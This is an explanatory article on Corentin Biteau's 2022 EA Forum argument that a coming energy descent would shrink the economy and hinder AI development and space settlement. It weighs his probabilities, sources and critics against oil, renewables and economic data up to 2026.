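# Corentin Biteau's argument that falling energy supply will limit AI and longtermist plans

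## What did Biteau claim, and where did the argument come from?

In August 2022, Corentin Biteau, a French member of the effective altruism movement, published *The great energy descent (short version)* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, along with three longer posts and a 140-page supporting document. He argued that the supply of fossil fuels will decline within decades, that nothing will replace them in time at the scale needed, and that the economy will shrink as a result. He added that a shrinking economy could prevent advanced AI and the settlement of space, both important in the movement's thinking about the future.

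Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry about events that could cut that future short, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Biteau uses to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some also greatly value a future in which humanity spreads to other stars. Both the risks and the expansion would require a civilisation with a great deal of energy.

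Biteau wrote for a contest that invited attacks on such presuppositions. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, offered $100,000 in prizes for critical work on EA's ideas and organisations. The money came from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The formats they suggested included red teaming, which means looking for the strongest reasonable case against something, regardless of one's own view. Biteau posted his entry on 31 August, a day before the deadline.

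### The author and his method

According to his forum profile, Biteau lives in Lyon, came across EA in 2018 and works as an independent researcher with EA France. In the 2022 posts, he called himself a developer. He had no background in energy and at first assumed that depletion was a minor issue and that the reason to adopt renewables was climate change. Talks by French energy specialists changed his mind. He then spent more than a year, and by his count hundreds of hours, on the posts.

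Biteau acknowledged that he had made no original calculations and had mostly aggregated what experts had said. He wrote that he lacked the skills to build scenarios with error bars or to estimate the cost-effectiveness of responses. He preferred authors who had already synthesised a field, which left him with less depth on technical questions. He first thought mineral depletion was important, then decided it wasn't, and later returned to his original view.

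Biteau did claim breadth. He thought most energy studies focus on how many solar panels or reactors would replace a given quantity of oil, and miss limits that come from a neighbouring subject such as mining or finance. He has a point, since a plan can be sound for electricity and still fail for lack of copper or credit. But he also said he would concentrate on limits and leave others to weigh the advantages against the drawbacks. Someone who searches many fields for obstacles will find many, and their number is little evidence of how hard each one is to get around.

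David Denkenberger, a reviewer from inside the movement, pressed Biteau on this point. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He expected that once a technology is on the market, high energy prices would create an enormous incentive to scale it up. Biteau replied that prices cannot rise very far before customers stop buying, which limits the money available for new mines, smelters and power plants. They did not settle the matter, and much of the later dispute depends on it.

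### The chain of claims

The argument runs in six steps.

1. Fossil fuel production peaks and then declines. Peak oil is the moment when oil production reaches its maximum and begins to decline. It does not mean that oil runs out. Companies extract the best and most accessible deposits first, so later barrels cost more money and more energy. Biteau expected oil to decline before 2040, with gas and coal lasting somewhat longer.
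2. Substitutes grow too slowly to fill the gap. Solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear plants depend on mines, factories and lorries that now run on fossil fuels, and past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years. Biteau leaned here on a Finnish report about the minerals that a full replacement would need.
3. The world's energy supply falls. This is the energy descent itself: a lasting fall in the energy available to the world, which Biteau expects within decades.
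4. Economic output falls too. Biteau held that GDP follows energy closely and that the world as a whole will not break the link.
5. Finance and trade may break down. Banks, pension systems and public budgets count on growth. If they fail, they could take down the long supply chains that also keep the energy system in repair, and the descent would speed up.
6. AI development and space settlement may fail. Biteau's case about AI rests on investment and supply chains. He regarded AI's own energy use as a very small fraction of the total.

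The dispute over these steps uses several technical terms. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. Decoupling of energy from GDP is relative when energy use grows more slowly than GDP, and absolute when energy use falls while GDP grows. Step 4 requires only that absolute decoupling does not occur at world level, and Biteau did not deny that economies can use energy more efficiently. An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that combines economy, energy and climate to produce transition scenarios. Biteau argued that most official scenarios include no energy descent because most IAMs leave out limits on fuels and minerals and assume that one resource can substitute perfectly for another.

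A reader can accept some of the steps and reject others. Someone who expects solar power and batteries to grow fast enough can agree that oil will peak soon and still reject everything from step 3 onwards. Someone else might accept that energy supply will fall modestly but think that efficiency gains will more than make up for it. Biteau presented the first four steps as very likely and the last two as risks, and he warned that his account of how societies would react was speculative because hardly anyone had studied the question.

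Biteau set out to challenge the assumption that past growth will continue. In the short version, he described it as the belief that humanity's future will be an industrial civilisation much like the present one, an "extended present". He took EA's view to be that energy growth will continue for decades, with innovation solving any shortage. He had little evidence for that reading, having found only one forum post on the subject, from 2016, and some scattered references. He did note that 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, had asked for research on whether resource depletion poses an existential risk, even if few members of the movement had worked on the question.

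### The probabilities he gave

On advice, Biteau put numbers on his main claims, though he said he had little experience in doing so.

| Claim | Time frame | Biteau's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The world enters an energy descent | Next decades | Over 85% |
| A long-term energy descent would cause a long-term recession | None given | 95% |
| A great energy-induced financial crisis occurs | Within 10 years | 70% |
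| A great energy-induced financial crisis occurs | Within 30 years | 95% |
| All societies suffer a sudden and brutal collapse | This century | 20% |
| Humanity never settles other solar systems | None given | 99% |

The first figure, a 90% chance that energy production falls before 2050, is roughly consistent with his other estimates. He put 93% on total fossil fuel production peaking before 2050 and 95% on renewables and nuclear power failing to scale up fast enough to offset the decline, which multiply to about 88%. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives a roughly 80% chance of an energy descent that causes a long recession. These probabilities are high for a forecast that depends on geology, technology and politics. They also leave little room for the possibility that the same mistaken assumption affects several steps.

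Biteau was surer of an energy-induced financial crisis than of the descent itself. The two figures are compatible because an oil shock can cause a crisis even if supply later recovers. He read the recessions of the 1970s and the crash of 2008 this way.

Biteau took the 20% probability of collapse from Nate Hagens, an American writer and podcast host on energy and society, who thinks people are more likely to reorganise under pressure. Collapse here means a sudden and severe breakdown of a society's economy and institutions, rather than a long recession. The other 80% covers a wide range of outcomes, still with less energy and less wealth.

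The 99% figure could be right even if the rest of the argument were wrong, because Biteau also pointed out that chemical rockets are already close to their maximum speed, which would keep the stars out of reach of a rich civilisation as well as a poor one. He gave no probability for the effect on AI. He wrote only that AGI would become less likely if it had not appeared before energy supply began to fall, and he asked for help from people who knew the field.

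### Where the ideas came from

Biteau credited the French specialists Jean-Marc Jancovici, Gaël Giraud and "especially" Arthur Keller with drawing him into the subject. France has a livelier public debate on energy depletion than most countries, and Biteau saw himself partly as bringing that debate to an English-speaking audience that had heard little of it.

Jancovici, an engineer by training, co-founded the consultancy Carbone 4 and is the founding president of The Shift Project, a think tank on energy and climate. He set out his view on Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification. He argued that coal, oil and gas power the machines that replaced human muscle, so a country's energy use measures the size of its working fleet of machines. When he plotted world GDP against world energy consumption from 1965 onwards, he got almost a straight line, bent slightly by gains in efficiency. Some countries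 appear to have decoupled GDP from energy use, but he attributed this to trade, since the factories that supply them now burn their fuel abroad.

He expresses the link as a product of two ratios:

GDP / population = (GDP / energy) × (energy / population)

By his figures, world energy use per person grew by about 2.5% a year in the century before 1980 and by 0.4% a year in the three decades after. GDP per unit of energy has risen by about 0.8% a year since 1960. GDP per person is the product of these two quantities, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs, and it fell from about 3% a year to 1.2%. On this reading, slower growth in energy use is the underlying cause of the economic slowdown in rich countries since the oil shocks.

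The equation cannot prove that, because it is true by definition and would also hold if a sluggish economy had led people to buy less energy. Jancovici argues for cause and effect partly from timing, since energy supply dipped shortly before GDP did on several occasions. He also argues from physics that moving a mass or stripping the oxygen from iron ore takes a minimum amount of energy that no invention can lower. This is true for each kilogram of steel, but it doesn't determine how much steel or movement a unit of GDP requires.

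Economists usually expect a scarce good to become steadily more expensive, which gives buyers and inventors time to react. Jancovici objects that oil is different because the whole economy depends on it. If less oil is available, fewer lorries and ships run, output falls, and people earn less, so the new price may be higher or lower than the old one. Depletion would then lower GDP without a clear warning from the market. Biteau adopted the practical conclusion and advised his readers to watch quantities and rely less on prices. His answer to Denkenberger is based on the same idea.

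He also borrowed Jancovici's comparison of energy use to slave labour. On Radio Ecoshock, a radio programme about the environment, Jancovici said that the average French worker has the mechanical equivalent of 500 slaves. Biteau put the figure at 400 for the average French person and about twice that for an American.

Jancovici also influenced step 1. Biteau (2022), in *The great energy descent - Post 3*, explained that official reserve figures are unreliable because oil companies and producer states gain from overstating them. He relied instead on a French report by The Shift Project, based on data from Rystad Energy, a private firm whose figures the industry buys. That is a sensible choice of data, but it means that one circle of experts supplied both the oil forecast and the theory of what it implies for the economy.

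Giraud, an economist, provided academic support for step 4 in a paper with Zeynep Kahraman, which ties growth more closely to energy than to labour or capital. Keller's contribution is harder to trace because Biteau singled him out but attributed no particular figure or study to him.

Biteau took much of his wider picture from Hagens, including the idea that money is a claim on energy and resources. *Reality Blind*, a book by Hagens and DJ White, lists the properties that a replacement for fossil fuels would need, such as a high EROI, affordability, speed of deployment and proof at industrial scale. Biteau promised to change his mind if an alternative met every criterion. The commitment is clear, but the test is strict, because a mix of sources could replace fossil fuels even if no single source met them all.

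Hagens and Jancovici had barely looked at each other's work before they recorded their conversation, and Hagens took their agreement as a sign that the story is "robust". Their agreement is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be. Both men work in the spirit of biophysical economics, a school that treats energy and materials, as well as labour and capital, as the basis of production, and both knew Reiner Kümmel, one of its theorists.

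An unexpected part of the argument came from Richard Heinberg, the American author of *Power*, who holds that humanity is "overpowered", meaning it has so much energy that it could destroy itself by accident. Biteau concluded in the third post that unlimited energy would make the world's situation worse, because it would give people more time and means to build dangerous technologies. Falling energy supply could therefore reduce some of the dangers that worry longtermists, although it also threatens the future they hope for.

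For the phrase "energy descent", Biteau cited an academic article, *Energy Descent as a Post-Carbon Transition Scenario*, which is more cautious than he was. It criticises studies that claim to prove renewables can power the present economy. It stresses how uncertain the outcome is, and so recommends that rich regions plan for an energy descent as one plausible future. Biteau's figure of over 85% goes well beyond this, because doubt about whether renewables will suffice is a reason to prepare but not evidence that they will fail.

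### How the EA community received it

The first commenter on the short version welcomed it and asked for other transition scenarios, fuller counterarguments, and an explanation of why the world could not build an abundant energy system from common minerals alone. Biteau agreed that more scenarios would help.

The contest judges reached a similar verdict. On 1 October 2022 they announced prizes for 31 of the 341 submissions, and the short version won one of the 20 honourable mentions, worth $1,000. They liked that it argued for a "really-big-if-true feature of the world" with consequences for many EA priorities, but found it weak on how the world might adapt to avoid the worst outcomes. They also cautioned that only two judges had scored some of the honourable mentions and that readers should not take the prizes as strong endorsements.

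The longer posts say more about adaptation, including substitution, investment and rationing, but fewer people seem to have read them. The summary, which Biteau posted under the username CB, received 74 points of karma, the forum's measure of approval. Parts one, two and three received 47, 22 and 20. Biteau later added a note that many people stopped at the summary, which he considered the least convincing of the four posts because it contained so little data. His fullest discussion of AI is in the second part.

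A second distinction followed in January 2023, when Biteau reported that his post was apparently the "Most Underrated EA Forum Post in 2022". The label comes from *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable (or underrated)* (Lizka, 2023). Lizka Vaintrob, who had also helped to organise the contest, ranked posts by dividing the number of users who had marked each one as "most valuable" by its karma raised to the power of 1.5. Under this formula, a post with four times the karma of another needs eight times the votes to rank equally. Biteau's post came first with three votes. Lizka called the list very rough and noted that relatively few people had marked any posts.

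## Can other energy sources replace fossil fuels in time?

The first three steps of the chain make up the supply argument. Many replies to it appeared in the comments on *The great energy descent (short version)*. The longest came from Robin, a commenter who works with integrated assessment models and who debated Biteau from September 2022 into 2023.

### Oil output since November 2018

Biteau began by noting that the world was extracting about three times as much oil as it found. Discoveries of conventional oil, the kind that ordinary wells produce, had fallen to their lowest level in 70 years. Conventional output peaked in 2008, according to the International Energy Agency. Most of the growth after that came from American shale, whose wells lose about 90% of their output within three years, so companies must keep drilling new ones. Total oil output reached its highest level in November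 2018, 15 months before the pandemic cut demand, and Biteau thought it might never return to that level.

Evidence from the three largest producers seemed to confirm that oil production was at or near its peak. Saudi Arabia had said its production would peak in 2027, and Russia had said its own peaked in 2019. In a 2020 poll by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, nearly two thirds of US energy executives thought American production had peaked. Biteau also cited a warning from the oil company Total that by 2025 supply could fall short of demand by 10 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world production.

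He was also concerned about the energy used to extract fossil fuels. In a paper he cited, the energy needed to extract oil rises from about 15% of the energy in the oil produced to about 50% by 2050. For natural gas, the share rises from 6% to 24%. Only the remainder is available to the rest of the economy. If gross oil output stayed level, the remainder from oil would therefore fall by about 41%, from 85 units of energy to 50 for every 100 produced.

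World oil output has since passed the 2018 record. *Record High February World Oil Production*, Ovi's survey of US Energy Information Administration (EIA) data on the blog Peak Oil Barrel, puts it at 86.7 million barrels a day in February 2026, over 2 million more than in November 2018. Output outside the United States also reached a new high that month, so shale alone does not explain the recovery. A single month can mislead, and Kazakhstan had just repaired a fire-damaged power plant at its largest oilfield. But the September 2025 issue of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* had already given a record of 106.9 million barrels a day for August 2025, on a wider measure that includes other liquid fuels.

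The American executives were wrong, since US output averaged a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). Saudi output rose from 9.2 to 9.6 million because OPEC+, the alliance of oil exporters that includes Russia, was reversing its earlier voluntary cuts. Russian output stayed near 9.9 million. That fits a peak in 2019, but the EIA attributes the lack of growth to voluntary cuts and the war in Ukraine, so it is weak evidence of depletion. The predicted date of the Saudi peak has not yet arrived. Even when it does, the peak may be hard to identify, because a country that chooses to hold back oil may pass its geological peak unnoticed or appear to pass it years early.

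The oil shortfall that Total predicted did not occur either. Supply exceeded demand in 2025. Stocks rose by 313 million barrels over the first nine months, according to the November issue of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025).

These figures don't show whether Biteau's main forecast is right, since he expected the decline to come before 2040. They also measure gross output rather than net energy. But the EIA reports that shale companies are getting more oil from each well, and that they raised output in 2025 even as the average price of US crude fell from $77 to $65 a barrel. It would be surprising if the energy needed to produce each barrel were rising steeply at the same time, though production can take more energy without costing more money. Ovi's projections partly support Biteau. They show output outside the United States in December 2027 only 0.4 million barrels a day above its February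 2026 level, so growth depends heavily on the United States.

### Did the market expect scarcity?

In January 2023, commenter Ian Turner pointed out that crude oil for delivery in ten years cost less on the futures market than oil for delivery the next month. He asked why traders were not already paying more for oil if it was going to become scarce. Anyone who correctly expected scarcity could make money by buying the ten-year contracts.

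Biteau replied that nobody can predict oil prices ten years ahead and that traders have short-term incentives. Turner accepted that nobody can use futures to predict the exact price, but thought futures should reflect public information, including everything in Biteau's posts. He conceded that few people trade the most distant contracts. He also noted that experts had repeatedly predicted a peak in oil supply that did not happen.

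Biteau's position is consistent with Jancovici's view that depletion need not raise prices. But it means that neither high nor low prices could count as evidence against his argument, which removes one of the few ways to test it before the decline begins.

Until the Iran war, oil prices moved as the futures market had implied. World Oil's *EIA raises U.S. oil production forecast after record July output* (2025) reported an official forecast that Brent, the international benchmark, would cost $52 a barrel in 2026. Reuters' *US oil production rose to record high in September, EIA data shows* (2025) put Brent at just under $64 in late November 2025. A year later, with the war unresolved, it cost close to $96.

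Miguel Lima Medín, who broadly agreed with Biteau, suggested that investors in the futures might instead expect demand for oil to peak before supply does. Oil output can also fall because drivers buy electric cars, which would be a sign that substitution was working. In China, consumption of petrol and diesel has fallen for two years, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of world energy data.

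### Metals and the Finnish estimate

Biteau relied most on a Geological Survey of Finland (GTK) study of substitutes by the geologist Simon Michaux. Michaux asked what it would take to replace all fossil fuels by 2050, including those that power vehicles and industry. He estimated that this would require 221,594 new power stations of average size. The world had 46,423 power stations in 2018, including those that burn fossil fuels. He then compared the metals needed for the stations, vehicles and batteries with what mines could supply, and concluded that the world had neither the time nor the resources to replace fossil fuels within a few decades.

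The number of power stations needed reflects the small size of solar farms more than the difficulty of replacing fossil fuels. By the study's figures, 213 average solar farms produce as much as one average coal plant, so replacing 100 coal plants with solar would require 21,300 farms. That number would be the same even if each farm took only months to build.

A more serious problem with the metals estimate is Michaux's assumption that a renewable system would need about a month of storage to get through the winter and that batteries would supply it. This multiplied his estimate of the demand for minerals such as lithium. A July 2023 article on the website CleanTechnica argued that he had overstated the need for batteries by at least a factor of ten, partly because he ignored long-distance cables that carry power from places where the wind is blowing or the sun is shining. It also faulted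 him for assuming that renewables must replace all the heat in coal. A coal plant loses most of that heat, so wind and solar need to replace only the electricity it produces.

A commenter who raised these points with Biteau added that Michaux had dismissed pumped hydro, which stores energy by moving water uphill, based on a study of Singapore, a nearly flat country. Andrew Blakers, an Australian engineer, had mapped suitable sites around the world and found about 100 times as many as necessary. The commenter described himself as a layperson, and some of his figures are rough, but the central criticism does not depend on them. The shortage follows largely from one choice about storage, and designers have other options.

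Biteau's own argument about metals rested more on the time and energy needed to mine them than on the quantity in the ground. He first gave a figure of 7 to 15 years for a mine to go from exploration to production, and later cited an average of 16. Ore gets poorer as mining proceeds, so each tonne of metal takes more energy to extract. Recycling helps, but the best rates rarely exceed 60 to 70%, and rates for the small amounts of metal scattered through electronics are below 1%. Solar panels and wind turbines last 25 to 30 years and batteries 8 to 10, so he preferred to call them "rebuildables".

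Robin answered that manufacturers can already make solar cells and batteries without scarce metals. Companies have sold thin-film and organic solar cells for decades, though silicon cells are cheaper and more efficient. Silicon itself is abundant, and batteries can use iron. Biteau agreed about the panels but thought switching to other batteries would take years. Robin also questioned the alarming growth rates in forecasts of mineral demand. The energy industry uses small amounts of these minerals today, so quadrupling its demand may add little to world consumption. He thought lithium was the only mineral in those forecasts that would be hard to replace or to produce in larger amounts.

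Denkenberger went further and argued that minerals, unlike oil, are not meaningfully finite. Aluminium, iron and silicon make up much of the Earth's crust, and with enough energy miners could extract rarer elements from ordinary rock too. Biteau replied that the energy would be lacking. Aluminium is a fifth as concentrated in ordinary ground as in ore, and extracting scarcer metals would take far more energy.

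Biteau and Denkenberger both describe feedback loops. In Biteau's, less energy means less metal, which means fewer solar panels and still less energy. In Denkenberger's, common minerals are enough to build turbines, solar cells and heat storage, which then provide the energy to mine everything else. The outcome depends largely on whether renewable equipment returns much more energy than it takes to make, a point Biteau later conceded.

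One commenter dismissed the problem by pointing to better batteries, cheaper hydrogen and perhaps nuclear fusion. Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, also doubted many of Biteau's claims, but he thought this reply was unfair because it relied on technology that might not arrive. He suggested first estimating how bad the problem would be without any improvements, as an upper bound, and then accounting for the likely ones. Michaux's figures could serve as such a bound, though a loose one, since pumped hydro and long-distance cables already exist.

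### Storage through the winter

Solar power is weakest in winter, when cold countries need the most energy. Biteau cited a European study that found a grid covering the European Union, North Africa and the Mediterranean would still need a month of storage, and another estimate of up to seven weeks. He also quoted a claim that making a battery takes 100 times as much energy as it can hold. Robin pointed out that this comparison is irrelevant because a battery charges and discharges far more than 100 times.

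Wei Dai, a computer scientist, thought the posts focused on a scenario that nobody needed to choose. He said batteries could cover the hours between day and night, while spare solar and wind capacity, some reserve fossil fuel plants and changes in demand could cover longer shortfalls during the year. Denkenberger added that wind power peaks in winter and solar power in summer, so a suitable mix of the two removes much of the seasonal gap. He suggested covering the rest by burning crop and logging residues in converted coal plants.

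Biteau objected to each of these. Spare capacity takes energy and metal to build. Factories must run 60 to 90% of the time to repay their cost, which limits how far they can adapt to the weather. Europe's use of wood for electricity already contributes to deforestation. He would not count on fossil fuels for the reserve because they are finite. This last objection is weak on his timescale, since plants that run for a few weeks a year would use up the remaining gas very slowly. The others suggest that a renewable system will cost more than its panels alone, but they do not show that total energy supply must fall.

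### Trucks, steel and the speed of the switch

Only about a fifth of the energy that consumers use comes as electricity. The rest is mostly fuel, which Biteau considered the hardest part to replace. Diesel trucks carry ore, cement, turbine blades and maintenance crews. Steel and cement works need intense heat, which coal and gas now provide. Hydrogen could power the trucks and supply the heat, but after conversion losses it delivers only about 38% of the energy put into it.

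Biteau changed his mind about electric trucks within a day. He had relied on Alice Friedemann's 2015 book *When Trucks Stop Running*, which argued that batteries were too heavy for long-distance haulage. Robin showed him that Volvo was already selling electric trucks with a range of 300 to 400 km. Biteau revised his estimate upwards, and his objection shifted from whether electric trucks were feasible to how quickly they could be adopted. Their range was still about half what long-distance operators prefer, and he expected them to take at least 20 to 30 years to reach 70 to 80% of the fleet.

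For steel, Robin cited plants that smelt iron with hydrogen. Biteau accepted that the process works, but said that smelters last 20 to 50 years and their owners have little reason to scrap them early. Robin expected high oil prices and climate policy to give owners that reason. If they did not, he thought countries could turn coal into liquid fuel, which would be terrible for the climate but would keep lorries running.

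Biteau calculated that supplying the world's energy with nuclear power would require completing a one-gigawatt reactor every two days for 40 years. For renewables, he cited a report by John Halstead, an EA researcher on climate, in which growth was accelerating in only 5 of 27 countries and stalling in 11. Robin checked the study behind these numbers and found that they covered only solar power and fewer than half of the study's 60 countries. Growth had also resumed in three countries where the study had found it stalled. Spain's solar output, for example, rose from 15.1 to 26.8 terawatt-hours in two years. Biteau accepted that this weakened the evidence, but he doubted that growth would be fast enough overall.

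The Energy Institute reports that the world's solar generation grew by about 30% in 2025 and reached 8.7% of electricity, almost level with nuclear power at 8.8%. Renewables were the largest single source of new energy, for the first time outside a recession. But oil, gas and coal each grew too, and together they added 6.0 exajoules, more than half of the total increase of about 10, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy*. Dalrymple reported in the institute's magazine that coal reached a record, although Biteau had noted in 2022 that its energy output had not exceeded its 2013 level. Biteau's observation that renewables add to fossil fuels without replacing them was still true in 2025.

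Solar and wind provided 3.3% of the world's primary energy in 2025. Biteau gives a figure of 1.36% for 2019, though the two may use different accounting methods. Fossil fuels supplied 86.2% in 2025, a record low according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. Primary energy counts the full heat content of a fuel before any losses, which makes the task of replacing fossil fuels look larger than it is. The think tank Ember, a partner in the Energy Institute's review, estimates that two thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as waste heat and that an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol or diesel one.

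Solar power supplied about 10 exajoules in 2025. If it kept growing by 30% a year, its annual increase would exceed 10 exajoules by 2031, enough to cover all the growth in world energy use at the current pace. At 10% a year, it would not reach that point until about 2050. Growth usually slows as an industry gets larger, and the consultancy Kearney warns in the same review that grids and storage are not keeping up with solar and wind. Even so, Biteau's 95% confidence that renewables and nuclear power would fail to offset the decline of fossil fuels requires both an early decline in fossil fuels and a sharp slowdown in solar, and neither had begun by 2025.

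### A shorter horizon

Biteau came to a similar view. On 29 July 2023, he wrote to Robin that renewables were improving faster than almost anyone had expected, and that papers on them became obsolete within a few years. He had underestimated how well societies can adapt. He accepted that the EROI of renewables is adequate and now thought it more likely that energy use would keep growing through the transition, but he did not update his earlier figures. He did not consider this entirely good news, in keeping with his earlier doubts about abundant energy. When the critic of Michaux's study later wrote to him, Biteau said the criticism had reduced his confidence in that study as well.

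Biteau's concern shifted to the transition period. Limits on oil could arrive while most trucks, steelworks and fertiliser plants still depend on fossil fuels, and the disruption could damage the investment and trade that the transition needs. This claim is more modest than his original one and harder to dismiss, because it requires only a decade of disruption rather than a permanent shortage. He also remained worried about seasonal energy storage.

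The war on Iran, which began in late February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, soon severely disrupted oil supply. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day below the previous year's level, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The IEA expects average supply to fall by 4.8 million barrels a day in 2026 and then rise by 6.6 million in 2027, to 108.1 million, according to 崔 (2026), *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, a Chinese news report on the agency's November figures. That would be above the 2025 level, though still slightly below the agency's prewar forecast for 2026. Someone who looked only at annual output might therefore take 2026 for the start of the decline.

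The 2026 supply loss was sudden and centred on the Gulf, whereas depletion would lower output gradually and in many countries, and a safer shipping route would not reverse it. In 2026 the oil was still in the ground, and supply recovered by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October as exports resumed. By October, OPEC+ was pumping 97% of its pre-war volume, according to Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

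Biteau's revised worry, however, depends less on the cause of a shortage than on how long it lasts and which fuels it affects. Diesel recovered more slowly than crude oil because the war had disrupted exports of refined products and because attacks on Russian energy facilities had tightened supply further. In November, the IEA was still drawing on its members' emergency reserves, with 15 million barrels of diesel still to be released by the end of February 2027.

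## Would less energy shrink the economy or bring collapse?

Biteau was 95% sure that a long recession would follow if energy supply fell for many years. He reasoned that every product takes energy to make and move, so an economy with less energy produces less. He also cited data showing that world energy use and world GDP rise and fall together from year to year, with a correlation he put at 99%.

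Energy has a much smaller role in standard economics. Firms in a competitive market buy more of an input until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs, so a 1% cut in an input lowers output by roughly 1% times that input's share of total costs. Denkenberger put energy at about 8% of the world economy, so on this reasoning a loss of 10% of the world's energy would lower GDP by about 0.8%. Biteau thought the small share was misleading because the other 92% of the economy cannot run without energy.

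### The statistical evidence

Biteau relied mainly on Giraud and Kahraman (2014), who studied 50 countries from 1970 to 2011 in *How Dependent is Growth from Primary Energy?*. They used an error correction model, a statistical method that separates the long-run relationship between two quantities from short-run departures from it. A 1% change in energy use went with a 0.6 to 0.7% change in GDP. At that rate, losing 10% of the world's energy would lower GDP by 6 to 7%, about eight times the standard estimate. For the rich countries of the OECD, they found a coefficient of 0.67 for energy and only 0.12 for capital.

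In a later version, narrowed to 33 countries, Giraud and Kahraman also test the direction of the link between energy use and GDP growth. They report that energy use "Granger-causes" growth, meaning that past energy use helps predict it, and that the reverse does not hold. The test only concerns timing, so a third factor could still drive both.

Robin pointed out that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Biteau accepted this and concluded that causation probably runs both ways, since a growing economy can also afford to invest in energy. The OECD regression includes energy efficiency as an explanatory variable. Efficiency usually means GDP per unit of energy, so some of the close fit may follow from the definitions, as with Jancovici's equation.

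Biteau also cited a peer-reviewed paper on energy spending rather than quantities. Fizaine and Court's *Energy expenditure, economic growth, and the minimum EROI of society* (2016) estimated what the United States and the world had spent on energy since 1850. Growth was slow when energy spending was a large share of GDP, as it was before 1945, and when that share jumped in the oil shocks of the 1970s. For the United States from 1960 to 2010, Fizaine and Court controlled for investment, population and unemployment, and found that the economy could not grow if energy spending exceeded 11% of GDP. They calculated that this limit corresponded to a minimum EROI of about 11 for society as a whole, or an average energy price at most twice the level at the time.

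The 11% figure comes from one economy's response to a few price spikes, so treating it as a permanent ceiling is risky. The American economy grew a great deal between 1850 and 1945 despite high energy spending. Biteau himself estimated in October 2022 that energy spending was about 13% of world GDP that year, up from 6.5% in 2021, yet the world economy grew by about 3%.

Tim Underwood, another commenter on *The great energy descent (short version)*, thought the year-to-year correlation proved very little. He said spending on fast food, clothes or home improvements would follow GDP almost as closely, because a recession consists of people cutting back on such things. Biteau replied that energy, unlike fast food, is a factor of production. The distinction is fair, but it comes from theory, and the correlation cannot confirm it.

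Burke and Csereklyei (2016), in *Understanding the energy-GDP elasticity*, used data on 132 countries to estimate how energy use responds to GDP, rather than the reverse. When they counted firewood and similar fuels, they found that household energy use responds very little, especially in poor countries. Semieniuk (2016) reviewed the statistical literature and found no consensus on the long-run link between growth and fossil energy.

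One way to reconcile these results is the model in *The role of energy in economic growth*, in which energy strongly constrains growth when it is scarce but hardly does when it is abundant. On this account, conventional theory works well for rich countries over the past sixty years because energy was cheap. The model gives Biteau a better argument than the correlation does, since a falling energy supply would move the world back towards scarcity. It also means that nobody can estimate the size of the effect from recent data.

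### Relative and absolute decoupling

The world has achieved relative decoupling. Robin noted that energy use per person had risen by about 12% in four decades while GDP per person, adjusted for price differences between countries, had more than doubled, which implies that GDP per unit of energy grew by about 1.5% a year. Jancovici estimates 0.8% a year since 1960.

If energy efficiency keeps improving by 1.5% a year, GDP can grow as long as energy supply falls more slowly than that. If efficiency improves by only 0.8% a year, supply has to fall by less than 0.8% a year for GDP to grow. A slow decline in energy supply could therefore coincide with modest growth, so Biteau's 95% confidence in a long recession depends on either a fast decline or an end to efficiency gains. He expected the gains to shrink because they had already slowed and physics limits how far they can go.

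Economic growth with falling energy use is called absolute decoupling. Biteau accepted that some rich countries had achieved it but thought the world as a whole could not. Like Jancovici, he pointed to factories that had moved abroad, and he added that even trade-adjusted estimates usually omit the energy used to build those factories. World energy use has kept rising, so there is no long period in which the world economy grew while using less energy. This is weaker evidence against global decoupling than it may seem, because energy was available and the world had little reason to use less.

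Much of the public argument about decoupling concerns emissions. In *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, Parrique criticises the excitement over Romania, whose greenhouse gas emissions fell by 75% between 1990 and 2023. But a country can cut emissions by changing fuels without using less energy, so that debate doesn't settle Biteau's claim about energy.

Garrett (2021) found that for 50 years from 1970, the world used one exajoule of energy a year for every $5.5 trillion of "wealth", which he defined as all economic output in history added together. He found no such constant ratio between energy and yearly GDP. If the ratio to wealth held exactly, steady energy use would mean no new output at all. The ratio cannot hold when energy use falls, because total past output never falls. The finding may describe how the world grew, but it can't be used to forecast what happens when energy supply shrinks.

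### What does a low EROI cost?

Biteau also argued that the energy system could absorb so much of society's effort that little would remain for anything else. He based this on EROI. If a source returns ten units of energy for each unit invested, one unit in ten goes back into producing energy. In general:

net share of energy = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Share left for society | Gross output needed per net unit |
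|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.01 | 1% | 101 |

The share of energy left over changes little as EROI falls from 100 to 10, then drops steeply. Researchers call this drop the net energy cliff. *Is there such a thing as a “net energy cliff”?* (2017) describes a growing body of research that links high EROI to high living standards and holds that modern societies need a minimum EROI.

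Biteau wrote that if solar panels had an EROI of 2, about half of society's resources, and perhaps half its workers, would go into producing energy. Underwood objected that EROI determines how many panels are needed but not how much each one costs.

He supported this with a calculation. The world uses about 150 million gigawatt-hours of energy a year. At an EROI of 2, it would have to produce 300 million, which would take about 150,000 gigawatts of solar panels. At $1 per watt, the panels would cost $150 trillion. If they lasted 20 years, replacing them would cost $7.5 trillion a year, or about 9% of world GDP in 2019. With the EROI still at 2, the share would be under 2% at 20 cents per watt and over 40% at $5, and at $100 the world could not afford the panels.

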